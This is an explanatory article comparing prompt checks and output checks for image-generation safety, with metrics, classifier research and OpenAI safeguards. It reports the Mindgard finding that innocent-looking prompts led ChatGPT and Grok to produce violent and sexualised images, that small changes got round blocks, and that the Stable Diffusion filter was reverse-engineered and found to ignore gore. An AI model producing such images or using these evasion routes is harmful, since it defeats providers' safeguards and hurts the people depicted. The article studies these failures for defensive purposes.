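# Checking prompts versus checking outputs in multimodal generation safety

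## How an image request is processed and where it can be checked

Image generation services turn a written request, often with an uploaded picture, into a new picture. People were making 4 billion images a week with one company's tools by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Providers' content policies forbid some pictures, and a picture that breaks the provider's policy is a *violating output*. To enforce the policy, providers put automatic checks around the *generator*, the model that produces the image, video or sound.

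Those checks can run at several points. A *prompt check* tests the user's text, and any uploaded image, before generation starts. A *mid-generation check* tests the unfinished output. An *output check* tests the finished result before the user sees or hears it, and a *joint check* tests the request and the output together. The evidence available to each check is different, as following one request from start to finish shows.

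Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a family lunch and types, "Take out the man on the right and make the light warmer."

### From the chat window to the generator

In ChatGPT, the message goes to the chat model, a language model that recognizes a request for a picture and calls an image generation tool. The chat model can decline at this point. A *refusal* is a model's own decision, whereas a *block* comes from a separate check that can stop the request even if the chat model would have accepted it.

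The chat model can also change the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, introduces a "thinking" mode that can search the web and expand a basic prompt into a much more detailed plan for the image. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe version of it. The text that reaches the generator can therefore differ a good deal from what the user typed, so checking one does not necessarily check the other.

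The lunch photograph then meets two layers of prompt checks, at least in the system that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes, published on September 8, 2026. OpenAI calls the first layer "upstream refusals". Before the request goes to the image model, a language model judges whether it breaks policy, and the service turns it down if so. (Despite the name, these are probably closer to blocks in the sense above, since OpenAI describes them as policy checks that it runs on the request.)

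The second layer is "input blocking". OpenAI uses a *safety reasoning monitor*, a model that reads text and images and reasons about whether they break a written policy. The monitor examines everything the image tool receives, and generation stops if any of it violates policy. OpenAI also analyses the uploaded image and the prompt together to find malicious edits, because an edit instruction often means little without the image. "Put him behind bars" is a joke if the upload is a cartoon pirate, but may be a smear if it is a photograph of a local councillor. The combined analysis happens before any output exists, so it is a prompt check, not a joint check.

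OpenAI also runs a narrower check on uploads to detect and report child sexual abuse material. It uses Safer, a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

Nothing in the lunch photograph sets off any of this, and the request goes to the generator.

### How the generator makes the picture

Most image generators follow one of two designs, diffusion or autoregression, or some mixture of them.

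A diffusion generator has three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. A second network starts from a grid of random numbers and removes noise over a series of steps, often a few dozen, using the prompt vectors to guide each step. A decoder then converts the cleaned-up grid into pixels. The grid is usually much smaller than the picture. The original Stable Diffusion, an open generator from 2022, represented a 512-by-512-pixel picture as a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell, 1/48 as many numbers as the pixels require.

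The second network learns its job from pictures that the developer has deliberately spoiled. Take a training picture in its compressed form, $x_0$, and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so a high $t$ means almost pure noise. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ given $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt vectors. To make a new picture, the generator begins with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats. Rearranging the same equation gives an estimate of the final picture at any step:

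$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The estimate is a blur early on and gets sharper, which gives a mid-generation check something to examine.

An autoregressive generator builds a picture in the way a language model builds a sentence. It represents the picture as a sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each standing for a small piece of visual content, and predicts them one after another:

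$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}, c)$$

where $c$ is the prompt plus any uploaded image. A decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Halfway through, a diffusion generator holds a rough version of the whole picture. An autoregressive generator that works from top to bottom holds a fairly complete upper half and no lower half at all. In some mixed systems, an autoregressive model produces the tokens and a diffusion model does the decoding.

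For an edit, either kind of generator also needs an encoded copy of the photograph to keep the grandparents recognizable. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at preserving the people and objects in a reference photo and follows edits more reliably over several turns. The same abilities make fakes of real people more convincing. A user can also reach a forbidden picture over several turns through small, unremarkable changes, so a check that examines only the latest instruction could miss where they are leading.

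OpenAI has used both designs. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were diffusion models, while the image generation that it added to GPT-4o in March 2025 is autoregressive and part of the chat model itself, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains. That makes GPT-4o a *unified multimodal model*, one model that both understands and generates text and images. (The 2.5 card does not give the design of the two generators it covers, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare.)

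When a chat model writes a prompt for a separate text-to-image generator, that prompt is all the generator receives about the request, and a check can read all of it. A unified model, by contrast, can use the whole conversation, including earlier pictures, so a check needs access to the same material. The text encoder of a diffusion generator converts whatever it receives and cannot refuse, so any refusal has to come from a chat model that handles the request first. A unified model could in principle refuse to draw what it would refuse to write, but in practice it often draws it anyway.

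### From the generator to the user

After the image is generated, OpenAI runs the safety reasoning monitor again, this time on the output, and withholds the image if the monitor detects a violation. This step is called "output blocking". The card doesn't make clear whether the monitor checks the image alone or together with the prompt. OpenAI says the monitor is trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies, which suggests that it may also receive the prompt. If so, output blocking is a joint check of the prompt and the image.

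The edited lunch photograph passes the checks and appears in the chat. It carries metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and an invisible watermark made with Google DeepMind's SynthID technology. Both can help someone establish later that the picture came from an AI model, but neither blocks anything. OpenAI also reviews some conversations afterward. For biological misuse, it combines automated systems with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

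Most of this was already in place for Images 2.0 in April 2026, but the upstream layer then consisted of safety classifiers, which typically score a request against categories learned from labelled examples. By September it consisted of language-model policy checks. A language model can usually work from the text of the policy, so a provider can change the rule by rewriting that text, though the check is slower and more expensive. The September description also mentions prompt intent and the combined analysis of uploads and prompts, which the April description does not.

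Images 2.6 followed on November 4, 2026. OpenAI made generation 50% faster, with the quickest setting taking as little as six seconds, and added short GIF animations. When generation is faster, a check of the same length takes up a larger share of the user's wait, and an animation has many frames to check. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6 that covers its evaluations and safeguards, so the layers described above are those of the September release and may differ in the newer one.

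### How to score a check

Research on these systems repeatedly uses three measures. *Recall* is the share of violating cases that a check catches. The *false block rate* is the share of permitted requests or outputs that a check wrongly blocks. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful output, and it describes the whole system, including the generator.

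The invented counts below are for a test with 200 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary ones. The testers run the generator on every request, even those a check would have stopped, to see what picture each one produces.

| Request and resulting picture | Stopped | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, violating picture | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Harmful request, harmless picture | 20 | 100 | 120 |
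| Ordinary request, permitted picture | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The false block rate on ordinary requests is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The attack success rate is 8 out of 200, or 4%.

In the middle row, a check blocked 20 harmless pictures that the generator had produced from harmful requests. Whether these blocks count as successes or mistakes depends on what the check is meant to stop. If it is meant to stop harmful requests, they are successes, but the system stopped only 92 of 200 such requests, so recall is 46%, not 90%. If it is meant to stop harmful pictures, they are mistakes, and the false block rate over all harmless pictures rises to 50 out of 1,120, or about 4.5%.

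For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured recall against pictures that a grading model had judged to be violating, by consensus over ten judgements. It calculated what share of these the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught. Together, the two layers caught 96.1% in the standard mode. This figure depends on the grader being right, and for Images 2.5 OpenAI acknowledges that automated labels may contain errors.

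Recall is also a poor guide to how safe a whole system is. Suppose a safer generator in the invented test produced only 40 violating pictures, and the checks caught 32 of them. Recall would fall to 80%, while the attack success rate would stay at 4%. The result was similar for Images 2.0, where the thinking mode had lower recall than the standard mode but an almost identical share of safe outcomes, because it generated fewer violating pictures.

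Even a small false block rate matters, because most requests in ordinary use are permitted. If one request in a thousand were violating, the checks in the table would stop about 900 violating requests in every million, along with nearly 30,000 permitted ones, so about 97% of all blocks would be mistakes. This problem doesn't show up in test sets full of harmful prompts, and neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card gives a false block rate.

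### Intent, appearance and context

The disagreement over the middle row arises because "harmful" is vague. It can refer to what the user intended, what the picture looks like, or what effect the picture has where people encounter it. A picture is often harmful in one of these senses but not another.

The user with the lunch photograph most likely wants a nicer keepsake. Another user could send the same words with a similar photograph to remove a witness from a picture that a court will see. The request and the output would be the same in both cases, so checking only those two things could not distinguish the users. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier messages or account history.

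A generator can also produce a disturbing picture when nobody meant it to. For example, a user might ask it to restore a great-uncle's torn wartime photograph, and it might fill the missing corner with a badly wounded soldier. An output check is well placed to find this because the problem appears only in the image.

Context is the hardest of the three, because the picture may look innocent. To test whether Images 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess its images, including infographics. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged them accurate enough that they might help. Such an image could pass for a classroom poster, and the danger is in what a reader could do with it. Similarly, a faked picture of two people having dinner can do serious damage if one of them is a real politician and the dinner never happened.

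Content policies tend to combine these meanings. The "other" category in OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 includes religious figures, compromising depictions of real people, and jailbreak attempts, which try to bypass a model's safeguards. An output check can often recognise a religious figure from the picture alone. It needs information about who the person is and whether the event took place to recognise a compromising fake. A jailbreak attempt is an action by the user and may not be detectable in the finished picture.

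## The case for screening the prompt

A jailbreak attempt may not be visible in the finished picture, but it has to appear somewhere in what the user sends, so the prompt is an obvious place to look. How much a check can detect there depends on how it processes the text.

### From word lists to written policies

Most content policies would probably permit an image generated from the prompt "a surgeon after a long operation, blood on her gloves, documentary photograph", because the blood is part of a medical scene.

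The simplest prompt check compares the text with a list of forbidden words and blocks any prompt that contains one. If "blood" is on the list, the check blocks a request for a surgeon with blood on his gloves. *Latent Guard*, a 2024 conference paper by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, gave Midjourney as an example of a service that used such a list. Lists need almost no computation, but users can get past them by rephrasing. They also work poorly for harmless words that can produce harmful pictures. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of "zombie", an innocent word that can produce violent pictures. A provider with only a word list has to block the word or accept some of those pictures.

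A text encoder offers a way around exact wording, because it turns phrases with similar meanings into vectors that lie close together. One check in the system that Zhao and colleagues built compares the prompt $p$ with a set $U$ of unsafe phrases and flags it if

$$\max_{r \in U} \cos\big(f(p), f(r)\big) > \tau$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The check can now flag a prompt containing "killed" even if the provider listed only "murder". The provider chooses the threshold $\tau$, and lowering it catches more paraphrases but also flags more harmless prompts, such as those about surgeons. A companion rule flags a prompt that is close both to a list of sensitive places and to a list of inappropriate acts, so it can catch pole dancing in a congress without banning either one alone.

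A single vector for a whole prompt has a weakness, which is that a long and mostly ordinary description can drown out one violent detail. Latent Guard gets around this by building a separate vector for each blocked concept $c$. A small trained layer weighs the words of the prompt by their relevance to that concept, so in "a man gets murdered" nearly all the weight for "murder" falls on the last word. The check blocks the prompt if

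$$D_{\cos}(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma \quad \text{for any } c$$

where $h_c$ is the vector for the concept, $h_{p,c}$ is the vector for the prompt as weighted for that concept, $D_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance and $\gamma$ is a threshold. To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around 578 concepts, and then a near twin of each with the unsafe part removed ("a man gets kissed"). Training pulled each unsafe prompt toward its concept and pushed the safe ones away. A provider can add a concept afterward, such as the name of a newly elected president, without training anything again.

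More recent work drops the list of concepts and grades the prompt directly. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, averages the vectors that the generator's own text encoder has already produced and feeds the result to a small network. The network grades the prompt for pornography and gore on scales from 0 to 5 and checks for five protected cartoon characters. Because it reuses the encoder's output, the added network has only 6 to 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for the larger of two standalone classifiers tested. It assigned the right pornography grade to 93.0–93.8% of prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 90.7% and 89.2% for the standalone classifiers. It raised false alarms on 3.8–6.6% of benign prompts, compared with 8.0% and 13.1%. The test prompts came from the same production process as the training prompts, so accuracy would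 probably be lower on ordinary traffic. A new category of harm would also require new labelled examples, which Latent Guard was designed to avoid.

None of these checks can follow a rule such as "no blood, except in medical scenes, unless the patient is a child", but a language model given the written policy along with the prompt may be able to. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They accept only text, so they could check the surgeon prompt but not an uploaded photograph of a surgeon.

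OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with general-purpose models and with Safety Reasoner, the company's internal policy-reading model. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under every one. The other two tests use F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are violations).

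| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training a model to read policies helped most when it had to apply several policies at once. In that case, the larger safeguard model beat the model it was built from by about 14 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points on the two ordinary moderation sets. The texts were moderation samples and chatbot queries, so the results are indirect evidence about image prompts.

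According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, and the company suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to examine, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on.

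Models also struggle with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name every rule a conversation had broken. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named the exact set in 38.6% of cases. Adding exceptions and conditions, like those in the surgeon rule above, cut this to 2.0%, and rewriting the policies around invented concepts cut it to 0.2%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% in the same three settings.

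These scores understate how well the models would work as prompt checks. If errors on different rules were independent, a score of 38.6% would correspond to getting about 94% of the individual rules right. A check also needs to find only one violation to block a request. The collapse on exceptions is more worrying, because a check that misses an exception can block the surgeon. This seems partly fixable. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related clauses, the same safeguard model's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, though this took many more calls to the model.

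### Rewriting the request

A check that finds a problem can change the prompt instead of blocking it, and some developers now build this into the product. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), an open image model, comes with a language model that clarifies vague prompts and cleans up unsafe ones before the generator receives them.

In Zhao and colleagues' system, if any check flags the prompt, a language model rewrites it, with separate instructions for sexual or violent content, offences against social norms, and ambiguous intentions. Ambiguous intentions need their own instructions because generators handle negation badly. "Naked running is forbidden" can produce a naked runner, so the rewriter has to turn the prohibition into something a picture can show. The system then checks the image for safety and, if the image fails, tries again with a phrase such as "in illustration style" added to the prompt.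 On a set of sexual prompts, the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 67.9% to 92.7% with one rewriting model and to 86.7% with a smaller one.

Other methods edit the encoded prompt, which no person can read. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, use a text classifier to find the most harmful pieces of a prompt and nudge their vectors until the classifier's score falls. A second version adds a pre-trained "safe suffix" to any prompt that the classifier flags. A nudity detector found 659 exposed body parts in pictures from the unprotected generator, 43 with the first version and 38 with the second. (Nearly half of the 659 were armpits, bellies and feet. For female breasts and genitalia, the count fell from 307 to 20 and 9.)

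Rewriting prompts works much better on some generators than on others. InGuard also edits the encoded prompts that its classifier grades as risky. Of the pictures that would otherwise have been unsafe, the edit made 67.6% safe on one generator but only 29.9% on another. This is presumably why so few of these designs rely on rewriting alone. InGuard also checks the unfinished picture, and *SPOT* (2026), another rewriting method, passes the finished picture to a model that reads images.

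When a system wrongly flags a permitted request, rewriting the prompt does less harm than blocking it. The user with the surgeon prompt gets a surgeon with clean gloves, which is annoying but better than no picture. These mistakes are harder to count, though, because a false block rate includes only blocked requests. Wang and colleagues therefore measured "benign disturbance", which counts a harmless request as disturbed if the system either blocked it or noticeably changed the picture.

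### What the request reveals

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a man asleep on a sofa and adds, "Make it look like my ex passed out drunk, it's for the custody hearing." The finished picture shows a man asleep on a sofa, which gives an output check no reason to block it. The plan to fake evidence appears only in the prompt, so a prompt check can catch it.

A user who has been blocked once will leave out any statement of intent, so stated intent mostly helps to catch careless users. But many people who misuse these services probably are careless, and a prompt shows what the user wanted even when the generator fails to produce it. If a user tries twenty times to make a forbidden image and every result is harmless, a provider that checks only the images would find nothing wrong, while one that checks prompts could suspend the account after the second attempt.

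Blocking a prompt early also saves the computation needed to generate an image that no one will receive. For most forbidden content, that saving is the only practical difference between blocking the prompt and deleting the image right after it is generated. If a service deletes a gory image before anyone sees it, for example, it's hard to say who has been harmed.

### Material that is illegal to create

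The best argument for checking prompts comes from child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to create or possess in the United States, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains. A prompt check that works stops such an image from being made. An output check can begin only once the image exists, so even if it caught and destroyed every such image at once, the service would still have created illegal material.

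The law also limits how developers can test output checks. Developers normally measure an output check by letting the generator produce violating images and counting how many the check catches. OpenAI says it is illegal to test models this way with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material. So a developer can't directly measure how well its output check would catch newly generated examples, and has good reason not to depend on it. The developer can run a prompt check without a generator, but still can't find out which of the prompts it passed would have produced an illegal image.

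The request matters for enforcement too. OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload this material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. The duty OpenAI describes applies to attempts, so the company needs to recognise the request even if no picture follows.

The argument supports checking the prompt first, but only if the generator waits for the result. A policy-reading model that runs in the background, as Safety Reasoner sometimes does, could return its result after the image is finished, which would lose the advantage of checking early. The argument doesn't support removing the output check, because any request that passes the prompt check still leads to an image, and an output check is then the last automatic chance to keep that image from the user. OpenAI combines prompt-level detection with context-aware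 classifiers, abuse monitoring, and human review of flagged cases. It also removes abuse material from its training data so that its models are less able to produce it.

The argument also doesn't apply to most of a content policy. A policy may forbid gore, cartoon characters and unflattering pictures of politicians, but the harm generally comes from showing or spreading them.

### Whether the words give the harm away

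The argument so far depends on the assumption that a harmful picture starts with a recognisably harmful request. Researchers have tested this by giving generators large sets of risky prompts and counting the risky pictures they produce.

The best-known early set is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a site for sharing prompts and the pictures made from them, in seven categories such as sexual content, violence and shocking images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that only 32.0% of the pictures made from I2P prompts were risky. Wang and colleagues ran the pornographic prompts from I2P on five recent generators and got risky pictures between 3.2% and 16.5% of the time. A check that blocked all these prompts would mostly stop harmless pictures.

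I2P prompts are often a jumble of phrases. Zhang and colleagues measured their perplexity, or how hard they are for a language model to predict, at 2,587. They designed their own dataset, T2I-RiskyPrompt, to be clearer, and its perplexity is 86. To build it, they collected 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o polish the wording, removed near-duplicates, and kept 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. They then ran these on eight open generators, making two pictures per prompt, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one picture was risky.

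| Generator | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Illegal trade | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 84.6% | 52.6% | 79.0% |
| PixArt-α | 20.8% | 92.8% | 88.7% | 77.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.7% | 83.0% | 70.9% | 82.0% |
| FLUX | 95.5% | 93.6% | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| CogView4 | 76.0% | 95.0% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
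| Janus Pro | 97.4% | 96.5% | 54.9% | 88.8% |
| HiDream | 78.1% | 97.1% | 80.3% | 90.3% |

The averages support prompt checks less strongly than they appear to, because they are high partly as a result of how the test was set up. The researchers had already tried the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those that failed to produce the intended content. Generating two pictures per prompt also gave each prompt two chances to produce it.

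The differences between generators are more informative, because all eight received the same prompts. The explicit prompts almost always produced violating pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but did so about a fifth of the time on PixArt-α. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt-α's developers built in some protection against pornography. For illegal trade, PixArt-α produced violating pictures more often than Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt check therefore has to be adjusted to the generator if it is meant to predict violating pictures, as Wang and colleagues did by setting separate blocking thresholds for each one, but not if it is meant to stop harmful requests.

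The opposite error, a harmless request that produces a harmful picture, looks rare. Wang and colleagues created 10,000 prompts by having a model describe real images, and they included borderline benign prompts. Depending on category and generator, the risky prompts produced risky pictures 21.6% to 94.0% of the time, whereas no group of benign prompts did so more than 3.2% of the time. A prompt's wording therefore carries a lot of information about whether the picture will be risky.

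Rare errors add up, though, when nearly all requests are benign. Suppose that one request in a thousand is risky, and that half of the risky requests and 0.1% of the ordinary ones produce a violating picture. In a million requests, the risky ones would produce 500 violating pictures and the ordinary ones 999. The 0.1% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower for a good generator. But even with an excellent prompt check, most of a service's violating pictures could come from requests that look harmless.

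Deliberate misuse widens the gap because a filter and a generator can interpret the same text differently. In other cases, such as a prompt involving a particular culture's customs, the filter may lack the background information needed to detect the problem.

### The June 2026 ChatGPT case

In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had found that ChatGPT produced graphic violent and sexualised images in response to a request that described nothing of the kind. The images included a man with a severe head injury and a frightened young woman tied up and gagged, according to IBTimes UK's _OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images_ (2026). Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding such flaws, but the BBC reviewed examples of the images itself. Peter Garraghan, the company's founder, said he was most concerned that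 the prompt had not specified the content.

Mindgard had told OpenAI in May and at first received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they say minor changes got around the block. After the BBC made enquiries, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it uses automated systems and human review to find and block harmful material. The researchers maintained that small changes could still produce disturbing images, as TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) also reported.

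This case is hard to catch with prompt checks because the text looked innocent. OpenAI could block a known prompt and its close variants, but a general rule needs some feature of the text to act on. The case doesn't favor output checks either, since OpenAI already had a check on finished images in April and these pictures still reached the user.

ChatGPT gave the pictures titles, including "Grim crime scene aftermath", which suggests that the harm may have been visible in words at some point. If the chat model wrote something similar in its instructions to the generator, checking those instructions would have revealed far more evidence of harm than checking the user's message. It is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the titles before or after the pictures were generated.

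Mindgard reported in July that the technique also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. When reporters tried the prompt themselves, Grok repeatedly refused, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be right, because these systems respond partly at random. If a prompt leads to a violating picture with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent attempts is

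$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 5%, a reporter who tries the prompt three times has an 86% chance of getting no violating pictures, while a user who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A prompt check applied separately to each of those twenty messages would receive the same innocent text every time.

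## The case for classifying the finished image

If the same prompt produced twenty pictures, some harmless and some violent, an output check would assess each picture separately. The main argument for checking outputs is that a violent picture looks violent whatever the user typed. The check therefore works the same way whether the request was blunt, euphemistic, written in Welsh or spread over nine small edits. It also examines the picture itself, which is usually what frightens, defames or deceives people.

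Checking the output also avoids having to guess the picture from its prompt. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, ran harmful prompts on five open generators with the external safety filters turned off, and had people label 1,500 of the pictures. Even counting mild cases, only 47.6% of the pictures from sexual prompts were sexual, and only 34.5% of those from self-harm prompts showed self-harm. The self-harm prompts produced violence much more often, in 71.9% of pictures. A prompt check could therefore label a self-harm prompt correctly and still be wrong about the picture, which matters if the policy has different rules for violence and self-harm.

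In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image layer caught more of the violating images than the prompt layer. However, the test defined violations by the image, which favours a check on the image.

All this assumes that the check can detect harm in the image. Developers have tried comparing the image with stored concepts, training a classifier on labelled images, and giving a model the written policy.

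### Comparing the picture with stored concepts

The public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 included an output check but no explanation of how it worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the check from the code.

The checker relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for pictures and one for text. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. A developer can therefore encode a phrase such as "explicit content" and measure how close a picture comes to it, without labelling a single picture. The checker stores 17 of these concept vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, and blocks a picture $x$ if

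$$\cos\big(f(x), c_i\big) > \tau_i - \delta \quad \text{for any } i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the picture's vector, a list of 768 numbers, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for concept $i$, between 0.18 and 0.22. CLIP usually gives a picture and a phrase a cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.3 even when they match well, so these thresholds are not as low as they look. The adjustment $\delta$ is normally zero, but it rises to 0.01 if the picture comes close to any of three "special care" concepts, which all describe children. This makes the checker slightly stricter.

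Suppose the generator makes a holiday picture of a couple on a beach, and the image's cosine similarity with "explicit content" is 0.185. The threshold for that concept is 0.19, so the user gets the picture. Now suppose the picture also shows a child building a sandcastle next to the couple. The similarity with "explicit content" is still 0.185, but the similarity with "young child" is 0.23, above that concept's threshold of 0.22. This lowers the threshold for "explicit content" to 0.18, so the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture.

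The developers had published the concepts only as vectors. Rando and colleagues worked out the words behind them and found that all 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the checker did not screen for gore. The checker also inherited associations from CLIP that nobody had chosen. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

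### Learning from labels or reading the policy

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of a phrase. A cheap version keeps an encoder such as CLIP fixed and adds one small layer:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f(x)+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p(x)$ is close to 1 for pictures that people labelled as violating and close to 0 for the rest. The developer can add a layer for each category of harm. Retraining the encoder as well takes more compute, but the classifier can then detect visual details that CLIP misses.

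Labelled training data seems to matter more than network design. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues built a set of 68,000 labelled images covering toxicity, privacy and fairness, divided into 12 tasks and 44 categories. They used it to train a classifier, ImageGuard, from a general vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text. Ordinary training on the labels raised the model's F1 score from 0.551 to 0.840. A custom attention module and an extra training objective added only another 0.020.

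A safety reasoning monitor can instead check the picture against the written policy, including exceptions such as the one for surgeons. OpenAI has used a monitor on outputs since it launched GPT-4o image generation. The company keeps that monitor internal, so outside researchers test general-purpose models such as GPT-4o in the same role.

### Where to set the threshold

If a classifier's score is a reliable probability, a missed violation costs $C_m$ and a wrong block costs $C_b$, then blocking the picture is the better choice when

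$$p(x)\,C_m > \big(1-p(x)\big)\,C_b, \quad \text{or} \quad p(x) > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

A provider that considers missing a violation nine times as bad as blocking acceptable content should block anything with more than a 10% chance of violating the policy.

When GPT-4o image generation launched, users could not edit uploaded photorealistic pictures of children. OpenAI used a classifier to sort uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child. It tuned the classifier to put ambiguous cases in the child group. This was a prompt check, since it examined uploads, but a classifier for finished images faces the same trade-off between wrongly blocking pictures of adults and missing pictures of children.

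The test included 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children. Recall was 0.97, so the classifier caught about 1,080 and missed 33. Precision was 0.80, so it labeled about 1,350 pictures as children, about 270 of them wrongly. The card's other figures imply that roughly 200 of those 270 showed adults, out of 919 adults in the test. So OpenAI was willing to misclassify about one adult in five as a child to miss only 3% of the children.

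Precision would be lower on ordinary uploads, because the test had more children than adults. If 100 of every 1,000 photographs of people showed children, the same classifier would flag 97 of the children and nearly 200 of the 900 adults, so only about a third of the flagged photographs would show children.

### How the checks score

For *UnsafeBench*, an early comparison, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected real photographs from the web and AI-generated pictures from Lexica. They labelled the images themselves, using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy, and dropped the unclear ones, which left about 10,000. The F1 scores below are for five of the categories. A dash means the check does not cover that category.

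| Check | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.590 | 0.423 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.210 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | – | 0.292 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.785 | – | – | – | – |

The top three are general vision-language models, and all are now very old. Performance also varies by category. Nudity looks much the same from one picture to the next, whereas hate often depends on a symbol and how the picture uses it. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures in the hate category, while Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful ones. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, including some with tattoos of neo-Nazi symbols.

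Newer systems still do better on some categories than others. In OpenAI's September 2026 test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the combined safeguards blocked more than 99% of sexual requests that did not end in a safe picture, but only 78% of such requests about wrongdoing.

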